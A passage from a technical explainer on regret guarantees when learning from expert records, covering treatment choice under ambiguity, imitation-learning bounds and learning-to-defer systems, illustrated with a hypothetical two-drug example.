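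In the world where the experts are wrong, their own regret is gp, and the limit is a fraction G/(G+g) of that. If G = g, the limit is half the experts' regret. If G = 9g, it is 90%, so an analyst who copies the experts gets close to the best possible guarantee.

The records can determine G and g. Suppose the analyst knows only that 90% of the group recovered on the older drug. The newer drug might cure nobody, which makes G 0.9, or everybody, which makes g 0.1. In general, if the recovery rate on the older drug is r, then G = r and g = 1 − r. The limit is r(1 − r) times p, and its ratio to the largest loss from copying is r. The table gives results for a group of 400 patients out of 1,000, again averaged over all 1,000.

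| Recovery rate on the older drug | Largest loss from copying | Best share to switch | Largest loss with that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 10% | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 90% | 0.036 |

Copying is nearly the safest course when the experts' recorded results are close to the best possible, but it exposes patients to a large avoidable risk when those results are poor. In the last row, even switching all 400 patients to the newer drug could lose at most 0.04, a ninth of what copying could lose. Trying something else can't make poor results much worse, though poor results don't prove that the doctors chose badly, since the illness may be hard to treat.

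The limit also depends on how much detail the files contain. In the original example, 360 of the 400 patients recovered, a rate of 0.9. If the files didn't mention the kidney condition, the 400 would look alike and no rule could guarantee a regret below 0.036. Because the files do mention it, the analyst can separate the 360, who all recovered, from the 40, none of whom did. The recovery rate r is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the limit is zero for both. The analyst can reach it by switching the 40, whose outcomes can't get worse. With these files, a learned policy doesn't have to inherit the doctors' 0.04.

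Further assumptions can lower the limit by narrowing the range of rewards the untried action might earn. For example, *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) assumes that similar cases on either side of a decision boundary would respond similarly.

### Treatment choice under ambiguity

Economists have studied the same choice as a problem of *partial identification*, in which data and credible assumptions narrow an unknown quantity to a range but not to a single value. In a simple example from Manski (2026), *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the analyst assumes nothing else. The possible range for a treatment's average outcome is then as wide as the share of people who did not receive it. In the agreement region, the range is therefore a single point for the older drug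 and the full interval from 0 to 1 for the newer drug.

Decision theorists call it *ambiguity* when someone can list the possibilities but has no credible probabilities for them. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), Manski was the first to distinguish treatment choice under ambiguity from choice under ordinary uncertainty, where enough data would settle the matter. Manski describes several criteria for choosing under ambiguity, and they lead to different choices about the untried drug.

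The *maximin* criterion selects the action with the best worst case. In the worst case the newer drug cures nobody, so a planner using maximin always copies the doctors if any of their patients recovered. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate from Gao and colleagues' estimator is also a maximin choice if the low reward it imputes is the lowest possible, because each estimate is then the policy's worst value compatible with the records. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) call maximin "ultra-pessimistic" and prove, in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, that under a mild condition a planner following it can keep the status quo whatever the data are.

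*Minimax regret* selects the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. If everyone must receive the same drug, the planner following Manski's formula copies the doctors when g is smaller than G and switches everyone when g is larger. If the planner can divide the patients, a share g/(G+g) of them receives the newer drug, the same share as in the two-world argument. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that this is the only division that minimises the largest regret when the planner knows the possible range exactly.

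For the 400 patients with a recovery rate of 0.9, the planner would give the newer drug to 40 of them, chosen at random. This lowers the largest possible loss only from 0.04 to 0.036, but it would also produce 40 outcomes on the newer drug, which the record lacked. Many hospitals would hesitate to let chance decide who gets an untested drug. Montiel Olea and colleagues likewise expect policy makers to be reluctant to expose only part of a population, and they look for the minimax-regret rule that randomises least often.

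Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, in their model, no rule, however eccentric, is worse than another in every world. In the two worlds, for example, raising the share of patients who get the newer drug helps if the doctors are wrong and hurts if they are right, so neither a high share nor a low one is better in both.

These calculations treat the recovery rate on the older drug as known exactly. When it is estimated from a small sample, the minimax-regret answer can change. Montiel Olea and colleagues study a setting from *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice* (2021), in which a government decides whether to adopt a policy based on trials in other countries. The effect at home may differ from the effect in the most similar country by up to a known limit. If that limit is less than about 1.25 times the standard error of the similar country's trial, the best rule is a simple cut-off,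 under which the government adopts the policy whenever a weighted sum of the trial results is positive. If the limit is larger, infinitely many rules are optimal, but none is a cut-off of this kind. Under one of them, the government adopts the policy for part of the population when the similar country's result is close to zero.

Sampling error matters little for the 400 patients. The standard error of their recovery rate is 0.015, whereas the newer drug's rate could be anything from 0 to 1.

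The case for dividing patients also depends on how the planner measures regret. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) examines a planner who minimises average squared regret, which penalises large losses more heavily. The optimal rules then always divide the population, however narrow the range of possible effects. The difference between the two measures disappears as the range grows without limit.

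An analyst willing to put a probability on the experts being right can avoid ambiguity and maximise the expected reward. Copying is the better choice if that probability is at least g/(G+g). When the older drug cures 90% of the group and the newer one would cure either everybody or nobody, a 10% chance that the doctors are right is enough to justify copying them. When the older drug cures only 10%, the analyst must be at least 90% sure they are right.

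## Proofs about copying an expert over many steps

So far each patient has needed a single decision. Many treatments need a long series of decisions, each of which affects what the doctor faces next. Suppose a treatment lasts 100 days, and every morning a doctor reads the patient's file and sets the dose. Each day the patient stays well earns one point, so a full course of treatment, or *run*, earns up to 100. The *horizon* H is the number of decisions in a run. A policy's value is now its average total per run, and regret is the number of points lost per run.

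Theorists of imitation usually assume that the records include the expert's action in each situation but not the reward. The simplest form of imitation, *behaviour cloning*, trains a classifier to predict the expert's action from the file and then uses the classifier to choose the dose.

### The expert's regret and the imitation gap

Write V* for the value of the best policy, $V_E$ for the doctors' value and $V_C$ for the value of the policy trained to copy them. Then

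$$V^*-V_C=(V^*-V_E)+(V_E-V_C).$$

The first bracket is the expert's regret and the second is the *imitation gap*. Suppose the doctors lose 5 points per run because they always respond to a certain symptom by cutting the dose, when raising it would be better. More records can shrink the imitation gap by bringing the copy closer to the doctors, but the doctors' regret stays at 5.

Even the second bracket reaches zero only if the analyst's policy class contains a rule like the expert's. It may not contain one if, for example, human demonstrators see and feel more than the robot learning from them, a case Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) mention in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*.

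The imitation gap can be negative, since a copy may happen to depart from the doctors where they were wrong. There is a limit to how much it can gain this way. Let ε be the probability, on any given day of a doctor's run, that the copy would have chosen a different dose. Now imagine that the doctor and the copy treat identical patients, who respond identically to identical doses. Until the first disagreement, the two runs are the same. Over H days the chance of any disagreement is at most εH, and after one the totals can differ by at most H points. So

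$$|V_E-V_C|\;\le\;\varepsilon H\times H=\varepsilon H^2.$$

The argument also covers doctors who sometimes choose at random, as long as the copy doesn't. In that case, ε is the chance that the copy's dose differs from the one the doctor actually gives.

The bound does not depend on whether the copy or the expert was right when they disagreed. The table shows the result for a policy copied from doctors whose regret is 5.

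| Disagreement per day | Largest imitation gap, either way | Copy's regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0 to 15 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 4 to 6 |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 4.9 to 5.1 |

For the least accurate copy in the table, the bound allows anything from a perfect policy to one three times as bad as the doctors. The most accurate copy is almost exactly as bad as they are. Making the copy more accurate therefore also removes its chance of beating the expert.

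### Why errors compound, and when they don't

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a regret bound that grows with the square of the horizon, because the classifier learns from the states the expert reached. If a policy copied from doctors' files gives one wrong dose, the patient may then be in a condition that none of the files contain, and the policy's error rate on those files doesn't measure how it will behave there.

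A more careful count improves on εH² a little. A mistake on day t can spoil only that day and the ones after it, so the expected loss is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(100+99+\dots+1)=5.05$$

points when ε is 0.1%, compared with 10 from the cruder count. The growth is still quadratic, and some treatments do behave this way. Suppose a single wrong dose causes a relapse from which the copy never recovers, because it has never seen a relapse. A copy that errs on 0.1% of days then loses about 4.9 points per run. An analyst who knows only the error rate on the expert's own states can't promise anything much better.

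The remedy is to collect the expert's advice in the states that the copy reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell presented a method for this, DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The copy acts, and the expert labels each state it reached with the action they would have taken there. The analyst adds these labels to the training data, retrains the copy, and repeats the cycle. DAgger outperformed earlier approaches in both video games they tried, steering a car with a human as the expert and playing Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert.

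To see what the extra labels buy, hand the patient over one day at a time. Compare a patient whom the copy treats for t − 1 days and the doctors treat afterwards with one whom the copy treats for t days before the doctors take over. Only the choice on day t differs. Suppose the copy disagrees with the doctors on a share ε of the days in *its own* runs, and one departure can change the total by at most u points if the doctors take over the next morning. The two patients' average totals then differ by at most εu. Adding up all H handovers gives

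$$|V_E-V_C|\;\le\;\varepsilon\,u\,H.$$

Asking the expert helps when mistakes are recoverable. If one wrong dose loses at most one point before the doctors correct it, the bound is 0.001 × 1 × 100 = 0.1 points, a hundredth of the quadratic bound. But if a wrong dose can ruin the whole run even under the doctors' care, u is 100 and the bound is 10 points, the same as the quadratic bound.

Asking the doctors what the copy should do does not reduce the 5 points of regret from their own mistake. Doctors who always cut the dose for that symptom will tell the copy to cut it, however many times the analyst asks. When the gap between the copy and the doctors is 0.1 points, the doctors' mistake accounts for about 98% of the copy's possible regret.

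Later work changed the accepted view of compounding errors in plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the *log loss*, which charges a policy the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each recorded action. If the expert is deterministic and its rule is one of the |Π| rules in the policy class, then after n recorded runs the imitation gap is at most of order

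$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where R is the range of a run's total reward. The horizon does not appear. The quadratic bound started from an error rate per day and had to allow for a different disagreement in every run. Comparing whole runs avoids that step.

The bound can still depend on the horizon through R and log|Π|. In the treatment example, R is 100 because points accumulate daily. If the right dose for a given file also depends on the day, the analyst has to learn 100 separate rules. With |S| possible states and A doses, there are $A^{|S|H}$ such policies, so log|Π| is H|S| log A and the bound is of order H²|S| log A / n. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman et al., 2020) proves a lower bound that matches this apart from the log A, so quadratic growth is real when every day needs its own rule. When one rule serves for all days, the bound in this example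 grows only linearly with the horizon, and it would not grow at all if the run earned a single point at the end.

Foster and colleagues also showed that when the class contains the expert's rule, no method that queries the expert does better than cloning in the worst case. This is consistent with the bound of 0.1 above because the worst case includes treatments in which mistakes can't be undone.

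### Two theorems about good experts

It seems natural that a good expert should also be easier to copy. Syed and Schapire (2010), in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, set out to prove it. Their expert may choose at random, their copy is deterministic, and ε is the chance at each step that the copy's action differs from the expert's. Each step's reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The first theorem holds for any expert:

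$$V_C\;\ge\;V_E-2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,H^2R_{\max}.$$

The second brings in the expert's regret over the whole run, Δ:

$$V_C\;\ge\;V_E-\big(4\varepsilon H^3R_{\max}+\Delta\big).$$

When Δ is negligible, halving the error rate halves the second bound, but the error rate must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the first. They conclude that imitating near-optimal experts takes fewer demonstrations.

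The decomposition adds the expert's regret to the Δ in the second theorem, so the bound on the copy's regret relative to the best policy is 2Δ plus the error term. For our doctors, that bound is never below 10. The first theorem shows that this is too pessimistic, because its bound on the gap goes to zero as ε does.

The square root arises because the proof handles two kinds of disagreement separately. When the overall disagreement is ε, a random expert may depart from the copy's action occasionally in every state, or nearly always in a few states. The proof uses a threshold ε₁ to separate states with mild disagreement from the rest. The mild disagreements contribute ε₁H²R_max to the bound and the others contribute (ε/ε₁)H²R_max. The sum is smallest when ε₁ = √ε.

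The paper claims no matching lower bound for either theorem, and neither is tight. The identical-patients argument requires only that the copy's action match the one the expert actually took, so it bounds the loss by εH²R_max, however good or bad the expert is. Syed and Schapire use the same reasoning in one of their lemmas, but they assume that the copy agrees with the expert almost always in *every* state. Their proof never uses that stronger condition, and the average error rate is enough. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and a maximum reward of 1, the first theorem allows a loss of 632 points and the second 4,000 plus Δ, although a run can earn at most 100. The identical-patients argument allows a loss of 10. The relapse example shows that this bound is tight to within a factor of about two.

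The intuition behind the second theorem is still sound. Syed and Schapire describe an optimal expert who chooses between two actions by coin toss in every state. Both actions must be optimal, so a copy that always takes the first one loses nothing, although it disagrees with the expert half the time. Their theorem can't show this, because at ε = ½ its bound is 2H³R_max, which is more than any run can lose. Making the idea precise requires counting records instead of disagreements.

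### A consistent expert is cheap to copy, right or wrong

Suppose the analyst considers 1,000 deterministic rules for setting the dose, one of which is the doctors' own, and discards every rule that would have acted differently from the doctors in any recorded run. A rule that differs from the doctors in one run out of 1,000 has about a 0.005% chance of remaining after 10,000 runs, and the chance that any rule that differs at least this often remains is below 5%. The remaining rules therefore almost certainly agree with the doctors in at least 99.9% of runs, so the imitation gap is at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 points. Doubling the number of runs would halve this bound.

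An analyst can rule out candidate rules much more slowly when doctors sometimes choose at random. If the doctors give the higher dose in half of all cases, the analyst needs roughly 10,000 cases to tell that share from 51%, and about a million to tell it from 50.1%. The error in the estimated share shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many.

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compares earlier results. To bring the gap between learner and expert down to some target, the learner needs a number of expert runs proportional to 1/target if the expert is deterministic. For a random expert the number is proportional to σ²/target², where σ² is the variance of the expert's total reward, and lower bounds show that this dependence on the target can't be avoided in general. The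 paper's own method also practises in the environment without seeing rewards, but the number of expert runs it needs depends on the target in the same way. It measures the gap under the reward function, from a given class, for which the learner falls furthest short of the expert.

There is one exception, for problems small enough to tabulate every state. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* that Rajaraman and colleagues obtained the faster rate for these problems even with random experts, though only for the gap averaged over all possible datasets. A case with one decision suggests why averaging helps. If a copier picks a recorded action at random for each kind of patient, it will choose the higher dose too often with some datasets and too rarely with others, but averaged over all possible datasets it will choose that dose exactly as often as the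 doctors do. Zhou and colleagues also prove a fast rate for random experts, but they measure the gap on a modified score that penalises both straying from a reference policy and large values in the learned reward. Their result therefore doesn't overturn the slower rate for the ordinary imitation gap.

The elimination argument holds whether or not the doctors' rule is good. Data from doctors who always cut the dose when they should raise it rules out competing policies as fast as data from doctors who always get it right. A mistake that every doctor makes every time is therefore among the easiest things for a cloning algorithm to learn, and the copy's regret quickly converges to the doctors' own.

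A learner can, by contrast, correct random slips from recorded outcomes, as with the two drugs, but here it doesn't need outcomes. If doctors who know the right dose slip on one day in ten, a copy that always makes their most common choice does better than they do. The two-way bound allows this because the copy disagrees with the doctors on a tenth of all days.

### Expert error in the newer bounds

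Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study questions that can have a huge number of correct answers, such as proofs or programs. The learner sees one demonstrated answer per question and no marks. This is a single-step problem, and the comparison is with the demonstrator. Joshi and colleagues don't assume that the demonstrator's habits belong to a known class of policies. They assume that the true reward function, in effect the answer key, is one of a known set 𝓡. From m demonstrations, the gap is then at most of order

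$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta\,\log|\mathcal R|}{m}}+\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{m},$$

where Δ is the demonstrator's average regret per question. This is a precise version of what Syed and Schapire were after. With a perfect demonstrator the first term vanishes, and a hundred times the data cuts the bound by a factor of 100. With a fixed Δ above zero, the same increase eventually cuts it only by a factor of ten. An imperfect demonstrator costs the learner twice, once through Δ itself and again through slower learning.

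The algorithm gives each candidate key a weight and chooses the answer whose accepting keys have the most total weight. If demonstrations are always correct, it then discards every key that marks the demonstrated answer wrong, and doubles the weight of any key that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer. The total weight never rises, because the learner's answer had at least as much weight as the demonstrator's. The true key's weight doubles with every mistake. With 1,000 keys that each start at weight 1, the learner can make at most nine mistakes, because a tenth would raise the true key's weight to 1,024, which is more than the total.

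For imperfect demonstrators the algorithm adjusts weights more gently, at a rate γ. If the demonstrators lose D points in total over a sequence of questions, the learner loses at most

$$(1+2\gamma)\,D+\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{\gamma}.$$

If there are 10,000 questions and 1,000 candidate keys, and the demonstrators get 400 answers wrong, then with γ = 0.1 and logarithms to base 2 the learner gets at most about 480 + 100 = 580 wrong.

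This guarantee holds for every key in the set at once, which has a consequence for shared mistakes that the paper doesn't draw. Suppose the set also contains a false key that accepts all 10,000 demonstrations, including the 400 wrong ones, and that no answer to those 400 questions satisfies both the false key and the true one. The demonstrators lose no points under the false key, so the learner may lose at most about 100. The guarantee therefore forces the learner to give wrong answers that the false key accepts on at least about 300 of the 400 questions, or three-quarters of those the demonstrators got wrong.

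An "expert error" in a bound can also mean sampling error in the recorded runs, rather than the expert's regret. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, present an algorithm that imitates an expert while also seeking out unfamiliar situations. Its regret bound over T rounds of practice contains a term $\epsilon_E T$, where $\epsilon_E$ is the largest difference, for any reward function under consideration, between the average total reward in the recorded runs and the expert's true average. This difference shrinks as the number of runs grows. Even an expert with terrible judgement would have an $\epsilon_E$ near zero if the dataset were large enough, so the term belongs to the imitation gap.

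Their regret also compares the learner with an unusual policy, one that does best on an objective that combines the worst-case gap to the expert with a bonus for reaching situations that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts poorly. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this policy beats the expert on the true reward.

Zhao and colleagues tested their algorithm on six Atari games, with demonstrations covering a tenth of the expert's play up to its first lost life. The full algorithm outscored the expert on all six, averaging 5.33 times the expert's score, while a method trained only to imitate averaged 0.37 times. When they removed the imitation reward and kept the novelty bonuses, their algorithm still averaged 4.71 times the expert's score, so most of the improvement seems to come from exploring, in games where exploring tends to earn points. They acknowledge that the method assumes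 novelty and reward are aligned in this way, and that their analysis doesn't directly apply to the version they ran.

### Noise that a learner can see through

Sriraman and colleagues study an expert that follows a good policy most of the time, but at each step, with probability η, a random corruption replaces its action. The learner sees only the corrupted behaviour, but the theorems compare it with the clean expert, which is a stricter standard than copying the observed behaviour faithfully.

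This can be infeasible with recorded runs alone. Even if the learner knows the corruption rate and the kind of actions the noise produces, the number of runs it needs can grow in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, and a lower bound shows that no method using only recorded runs can avoid such growth in the worst case. This happens, for example, when one corrupted action derails the rest of the run, because the learner can then learn about the final steps only from uncorrupted runs. With 100 steps and a corruption rate of 10%, about one run in 38,000 is uncorrupted. At a rate of 1%, more than a third are, so the problem is mild.

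Querying the noisy expert in the states the learner itself reaches can exponentially reduce the data needed, although querying brought no worst-case advantage when the expert was clean. The learner keeps its own run on course, and the expert's answer at each step is clean with probability 1 − η, however long the run has lasted. If the corruption is known, the number of rounds then grows at most with the square of the horizon.

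Two experiments by Sriraman and colleagues show that a student can end up better than the teacher it consults. In the first, they trained a small language model to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. The teacher made an error at each step with probability 0.2, and after its first error everything it wrote was noise. Cloning and standard methods of querying the teacher learned nothing after more than a million interactions. Their variant, in which the student always writes its own most likely next step and the teacher comments on that step, reached perfect accuracy. In the second experiment, on school mathematics problems, they made the teacher so random that it scored 0%. One version of their method still learned to solve some problems, while cloning and the standard query methods stayed at zero.

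This works because the noise is random. Sriraman and colleagues note that when the learner doesn't know what the corruption looks like, it may be impossible to tell the clean expert from the noisy one. They prove a guarantee for a deterministic clean expert under the condition α(1 + ρ) < 1, where α is an upper limit on the corruption rate and ρ is the largest share of the noise that can fall on any single action. This is equivalent to 1 − α > αρ, which means that in every state the clean expert's action must remain more common than any particular wrong one.

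Random slips satisfy this condition easily. If the doctors slip on one day in ten, the right dose still appears at least nine times as often as any wrong one. But if they always cut the dose for that one symptom, the right dose never appears with it, and the learner copies the mistake as if it were the clean expert's rule.

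## Proofs about deferring to a human

Unlike a copying algorithm, which takes the doctors out of the decision, a deferral system has a router that can send them the patients they treat better than the algorithm does.

### The regret of the team

For a kind of case x, write $\rho_H(x)$ for the human's regret, $\rho_A(x)$ for the algorithm's regret, C(x) for the cost of the human's time and d(x) for the probability that the router picks the human. Measured against the best action chosen at no cost, the team's regret is

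$$R=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[d(x)\,\big(\rho_H(x)+C(x)\big)+\big(1-d(x)\big)\,\rho_A(x)\Big].$$

A perfect router compares $\rho_H(x)+C(x)$ with $\rho_A(x)$ on every kind of case and picks the smaller. In the table, the doctors disagreed about 600 patients, half of them inpatients and half outpatients. The algorithm copies the doctors on the other 400. Each figure is a contribution to the average over 1,000 cases.

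| Patients | Doctors' regret | Algorithm's regret | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 in the agreement region | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 300 inpatients | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 300 outpatients | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

If consulting the doctors carries no penalty, a perfect router reduces the regret to 0.06. If each consultation carries a penalty of 0.02 of a recovery, sending the inpatients to the doctors adds 0.006 to the regret. The 0.04 from the shared mistake remains wherever the router sends those patients.

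Even a perfect router can use only what is in the file. Suppose 100 patients have identical files, and the doctors would cure one half while the algorithm would cure the other half. Someone who knew which half each patient was in could get all 100 cured, but a router can get only 50 cured.

A learned router must estimate both regrets, and each case it sends the wrong way adds the difference between them to the total. The order of training also matters. Gao and colleagues give an example in which a human judges every case correctly, but at a cost, and an algorithm can only draw a straight line between two groups that no line fully separates. If the analyst trains the algorithm before the router, the algorithm may settle on a compromise so poor that the router sends every case to the human. Training them together lets the algorithm specialise in the cases that a line can handle.

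### The router in the agreement region

Gao and colleagues' joint objective scores the human by the recorded reward minus the cost of asking. In the agreement region, it scores the algorithm by the imputed estimate, which assigns the untried action the low reward $r^s$. They don't work out how the router then handles the experts' shared mistakes, but this can be derived from the objective in a few lines.

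For one record in the agreement region, write π for the probability that the algorithm repeats the experts' action. The record contributes

$$d\,(r_i-C)+(1-d)\big[\pi r_i+(1-\pi)r^s\big].$$

Raising d by a small amount changes this in proportion to

$$(1-\pi)(r_i-r^s)-C.$$

If the expression is positive, training pushes the router towards the human, and if it is negative, towards the algorithm.

With recovery scored 1 and failure 0, the expression is (1 − π) − C for each of the 360 patients who recovered. The router sends these patients to a doctor if the algorithm is likely enough to give them the wrong drug. Once the algorithm copies the doctors, the expression is −C and the router sends them to the algorithm. This is sensible because they get the same drug without the cost C.

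For each of the 40 patients with the kidney condition, the recorded reward is already the low one, so the expression equals −C whatever the algorithm does, even if it would cure all 40. The router therefore sends these patients to the algorithm if C, the cost of asking the human, is positive, and their records have no effect on the router if C is zero.

As before, how the algorithm treats the 40 patients depends on the patients who resemble them. If the older drug works for those similar patients, the router sends the 40 to an algorithm that makes the same error as the doctors.

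A router can also undo a correction the algorithm has learned. Suppose the router can't distinguish the 40 from 5 of the 360, and the algorithm has learned from other patients to give all 45 the newer drug. Under the algorithm's choices 40 of them would recover, and under the doctors' only 5. But the objective counts no recoveries for the algorithm, and for the doctors it counts 5 minus a penalty for each of the 45 consultations. If that penalty is less than a ninth of the value of a recovery, the router sends all 45 to the doctors.

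The bound of δ still holds for the team, under the assumptions of the imputation theorem and provided that doctors go on choosing as they did in the records. The team's estimate has the bias

$$-(r^o-r^s)\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-d(x))\,\pi(a^c\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}(x\in B)\big],$$

because patients sent to a doctor have recorded rewards and need no imputation. Its size is at most δ, as Gao and colleagues state without a separate proof. The argument that bounded the regret of a chosen policy then works for teams as well: the team with the highest estimate is at most δ worse than the best team in the class.

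### Guarantees that need the right answers

Most proofs about learned deferral concern classification, where the training data include the correct label for every case. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) state the best possible rule for this setting in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*. The system should defer when the best expert for a case is more likely to be right than the most likely label. For example, if the most likely diagnosis has a 70% chance of being correct and the best specialist is right 80% of the time on such cases, the system should ask that specialist.

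The number of mistakes jumps as the model's parameters change, so training can't minimise it directly and instead minimises a *surrogate loss*, a smooth substitute. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) introduced a surrogate that treats "defer" as one more label. Each training case raises the score of the correct label and, if the expert got the case right, the score of deferring. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss gives the best deferral rule.

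With several experts, the surrogate can be hard to train. Montreuil and colleagues show that the version with one reward per correct expert multiplies a case's weight by one plus the number of experts who were right. If six of eight experts were right, the case counts seven times as much as it would in ordinary classification. Training then concentrates on cases where the experts agree and are correct, which tend to be easy. In one simulation, Montreuil and colleagues added redundant experts, which doesn't make the best decision harder to find. With 24 experts, the older surrogate had a deferral regret of 0.348, while theirs had 0.0002.

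Their surrogate trains the classifier and a separate accuracy estimate for each expert. For J experts and a total weight λ on those estimates, they prove

$$\text{excess mistakes}\;\le\;\max\Big\{2\sqrt2,\;\sqrt{2J/\lambda}\Big\}\,\sqrt{\text{excess surrogate loss}},$$

where "excess" means above the lowest achievable level. If every expert has a weight of at least a quarter, the constant is 2√2, or about 2.83. To guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the best, training must bring the surrogate loss to within about 0.0000125 of its minimum. The constant doesn't grow with the number of experts if each keeps the same weight, but the loss then gains another term for each expert, so there is more to fit.

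The guarantee relies on labelled cases with a recorded prediction from each expert. With such data, shared mistakes are easy to correct. The 40 patients would be labelled "newer drug" and no doctor's prediction would match that label, so training would favour choosing the newer drug over deferring to a doctor.

Treatment records contain no such labels. If an analyst used the doctors' decisions as labels instead, both the doctors and an algorithm that copies them would appear to be right every time in the agreement region. The rule breaks this tie in favour of the algorithm, which gives the 40 the older drug. The theorem still holds, but a mistake now means a departure from the doctors' decisions.

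### Information the files omit

One reason to defer to doctors is that they see things the records omit, such as how strong a patient looks. These facts are also hidden confounders, which can make the records misleading. Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024), in *When to Act and When to Ask*, and Gao and Yin both handle this confounding with the marginal sensitivity model.

In the earlier group of 100 similar patients, the recorded recovery rates were 50% on the older drug and 75% on the newer one. If hidden facts could have raised or lowered the odds of either drug being chosen by at most a factor of three, the recovery rate if everyone got the newer drug could be anywhere from 35% to 88%, and if everyone got the older drug, from 43% to 57%. These ranges include the earlier case in which the newer drug would cure only 39 of the 100 and the older one 55.

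Ghoummaid and Shalit turn such ranges into costs and train the system with an adapted version of Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate. The cost of choosing a drug is the other drug's upper limit minus the chosen drug's lower limit, which is the most the choice could lose. Here that is 0.22 for the newer drug and 0.45 for the older one. The conservative version of the cost of deferring is the lower limit for the drug the doctor did not choose minus the outcome of the doctor's patient, and the optimistic version uses the upper limit.

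For these patients, the average loss from deferring is −0.18 in the conservative version and 0.27 in the optimistic one, so the conservative system defers to the doctors and the optimistic one gives everyone the newer drug. If the hidden facts are as in the earlier case, 55 patients recover under deferral and 39 recover on the newer drug. If the newer drug would cure 75, deferring leads to 20 fewer recoveries.

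They prove that the choice their loss favours for a patient is at least as good as both the expert's choice and that of a simpler rule, which defers whenever the ranges leave the better action unclear. The proof requires the ranges to contain that patient's own outcomes, but the method estimates ranges for averages. When the outcome is recovery (1) or failure (0), a range from 0.35 to 0.88 contains neither value, so the theorem doesn't apply to the 100 patients. It is better suited to continuous outcomes.

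They also tested the method on real background data from a programme for premature infants, with simulated outcomes and one variable hidden from the algorithm. Their simulated expert chose perfectly whenever the mother had worked during pregnancy, which was true of 59% of cases. The system did best when it deferred to the expert in about 60% of cases, which suggests that it had learned which cases the expert handled well.

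Gao and Yin account for the uncertainty by letting each patient's weight vary over a range. If the odds of getting the newer drug could be off by a factor of three, each patient on that drug in the group of 100 can count anywhere from 2.3 to 13 times instead of five. They then choose the router and the policy with the best worst-case result over that range.

Gao and Yin illustrate the benefit with two hidden types of patient, equally common. Treatment gains 2 points for the first type and nothing for the second, which gains 1 point if left untreated. A human who can partly tell the types apart treats 80% of the first and 20% of the second, for an average gain of 1.2. Treating everyone would gain only 1, but the average gain among treated patients in the records is 1.6, because the human mostly treated those who benefit. An analyst who ignores hidden facts would therefore pick an algorithm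 that treats everyone. Gao and Yin's worst-case value for that algorithm is 1, so their system correctly selects the human. They also prove that the worst-case comparison is a valid bound on the true one when the dataset is large, so a team that beats the human in the worst case can be expected to actually beat the human.

Neither guarantee covers the agreement region. Ghoummaid and Shalit assume that every propensity lies strictly between 0 and 1, and Gao and Yin assume a minimum propensity for every action. Gao and Yin's range of weights is

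$$1+\frac{1}{\Gamma}\Big(\frac{1}{\tilde\pi_0}-1\Big)\;\le\;W\;\le\;1+\Gamma\Big(\frac{1}{\tilde\pi_0}-1\Big),$$

where $\tilde\pi_0$ is the propensity estimated from the files and Γ is the largest shift in the odds. When the propensity is 1, both ends equal 1 and the uncertainty disappears, however large Γ is. This makes sense as a statement about hidden facts, which can't have influenced a choice that never varied. But no setting of Γ can express the analyst's ignorance of how the newer drug would have worked.

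An analyst could express that ignorance in Ghoummaid and Shalit's costs by giving the newer drug the full range from 0 to 1. They don't consider this extension, but the costs for the 400 patients are easy to calculate.

| Choice | Cost for the 360 | Cost for the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Older drug | 0 | 1 |
| Newer drug | 1 | 0 |
| Defer, conservative version | −1 | 0 |
| Defer, optimistic version | 0 | 1 |

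The conservative system sends the 360 patients to the doctors and is indifferent between deferring the 40 and giving them the newer drug. The optimistic system gives the 40 the newer drug and cures them. Its reluctance to defer was harmful when the doctors had useful hidden information, but it helps here because they had none. For patients who look alike and must all receive one drug, the two drug costs lead to the minimax-regret choice. They would therefore also lead to switching a group with a 40% recovery rate to a drug that might cure nobody.

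Hidden information also makes it harder for a human and a machine to learn to work together. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) studies a machine that advises a human, who makes the final decision. If both see all the information and understand each other's rules, regret over a fixed number of rounds grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidate rules for the machine. If the human has private information, regret can grow with the square root of the number of candidate rules, so going from 100 rules to 10,000 can multiply it by ten. Regret can grow this fast even without private information if the human and machine don't understand each other's rules.

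### Learning while the system runs

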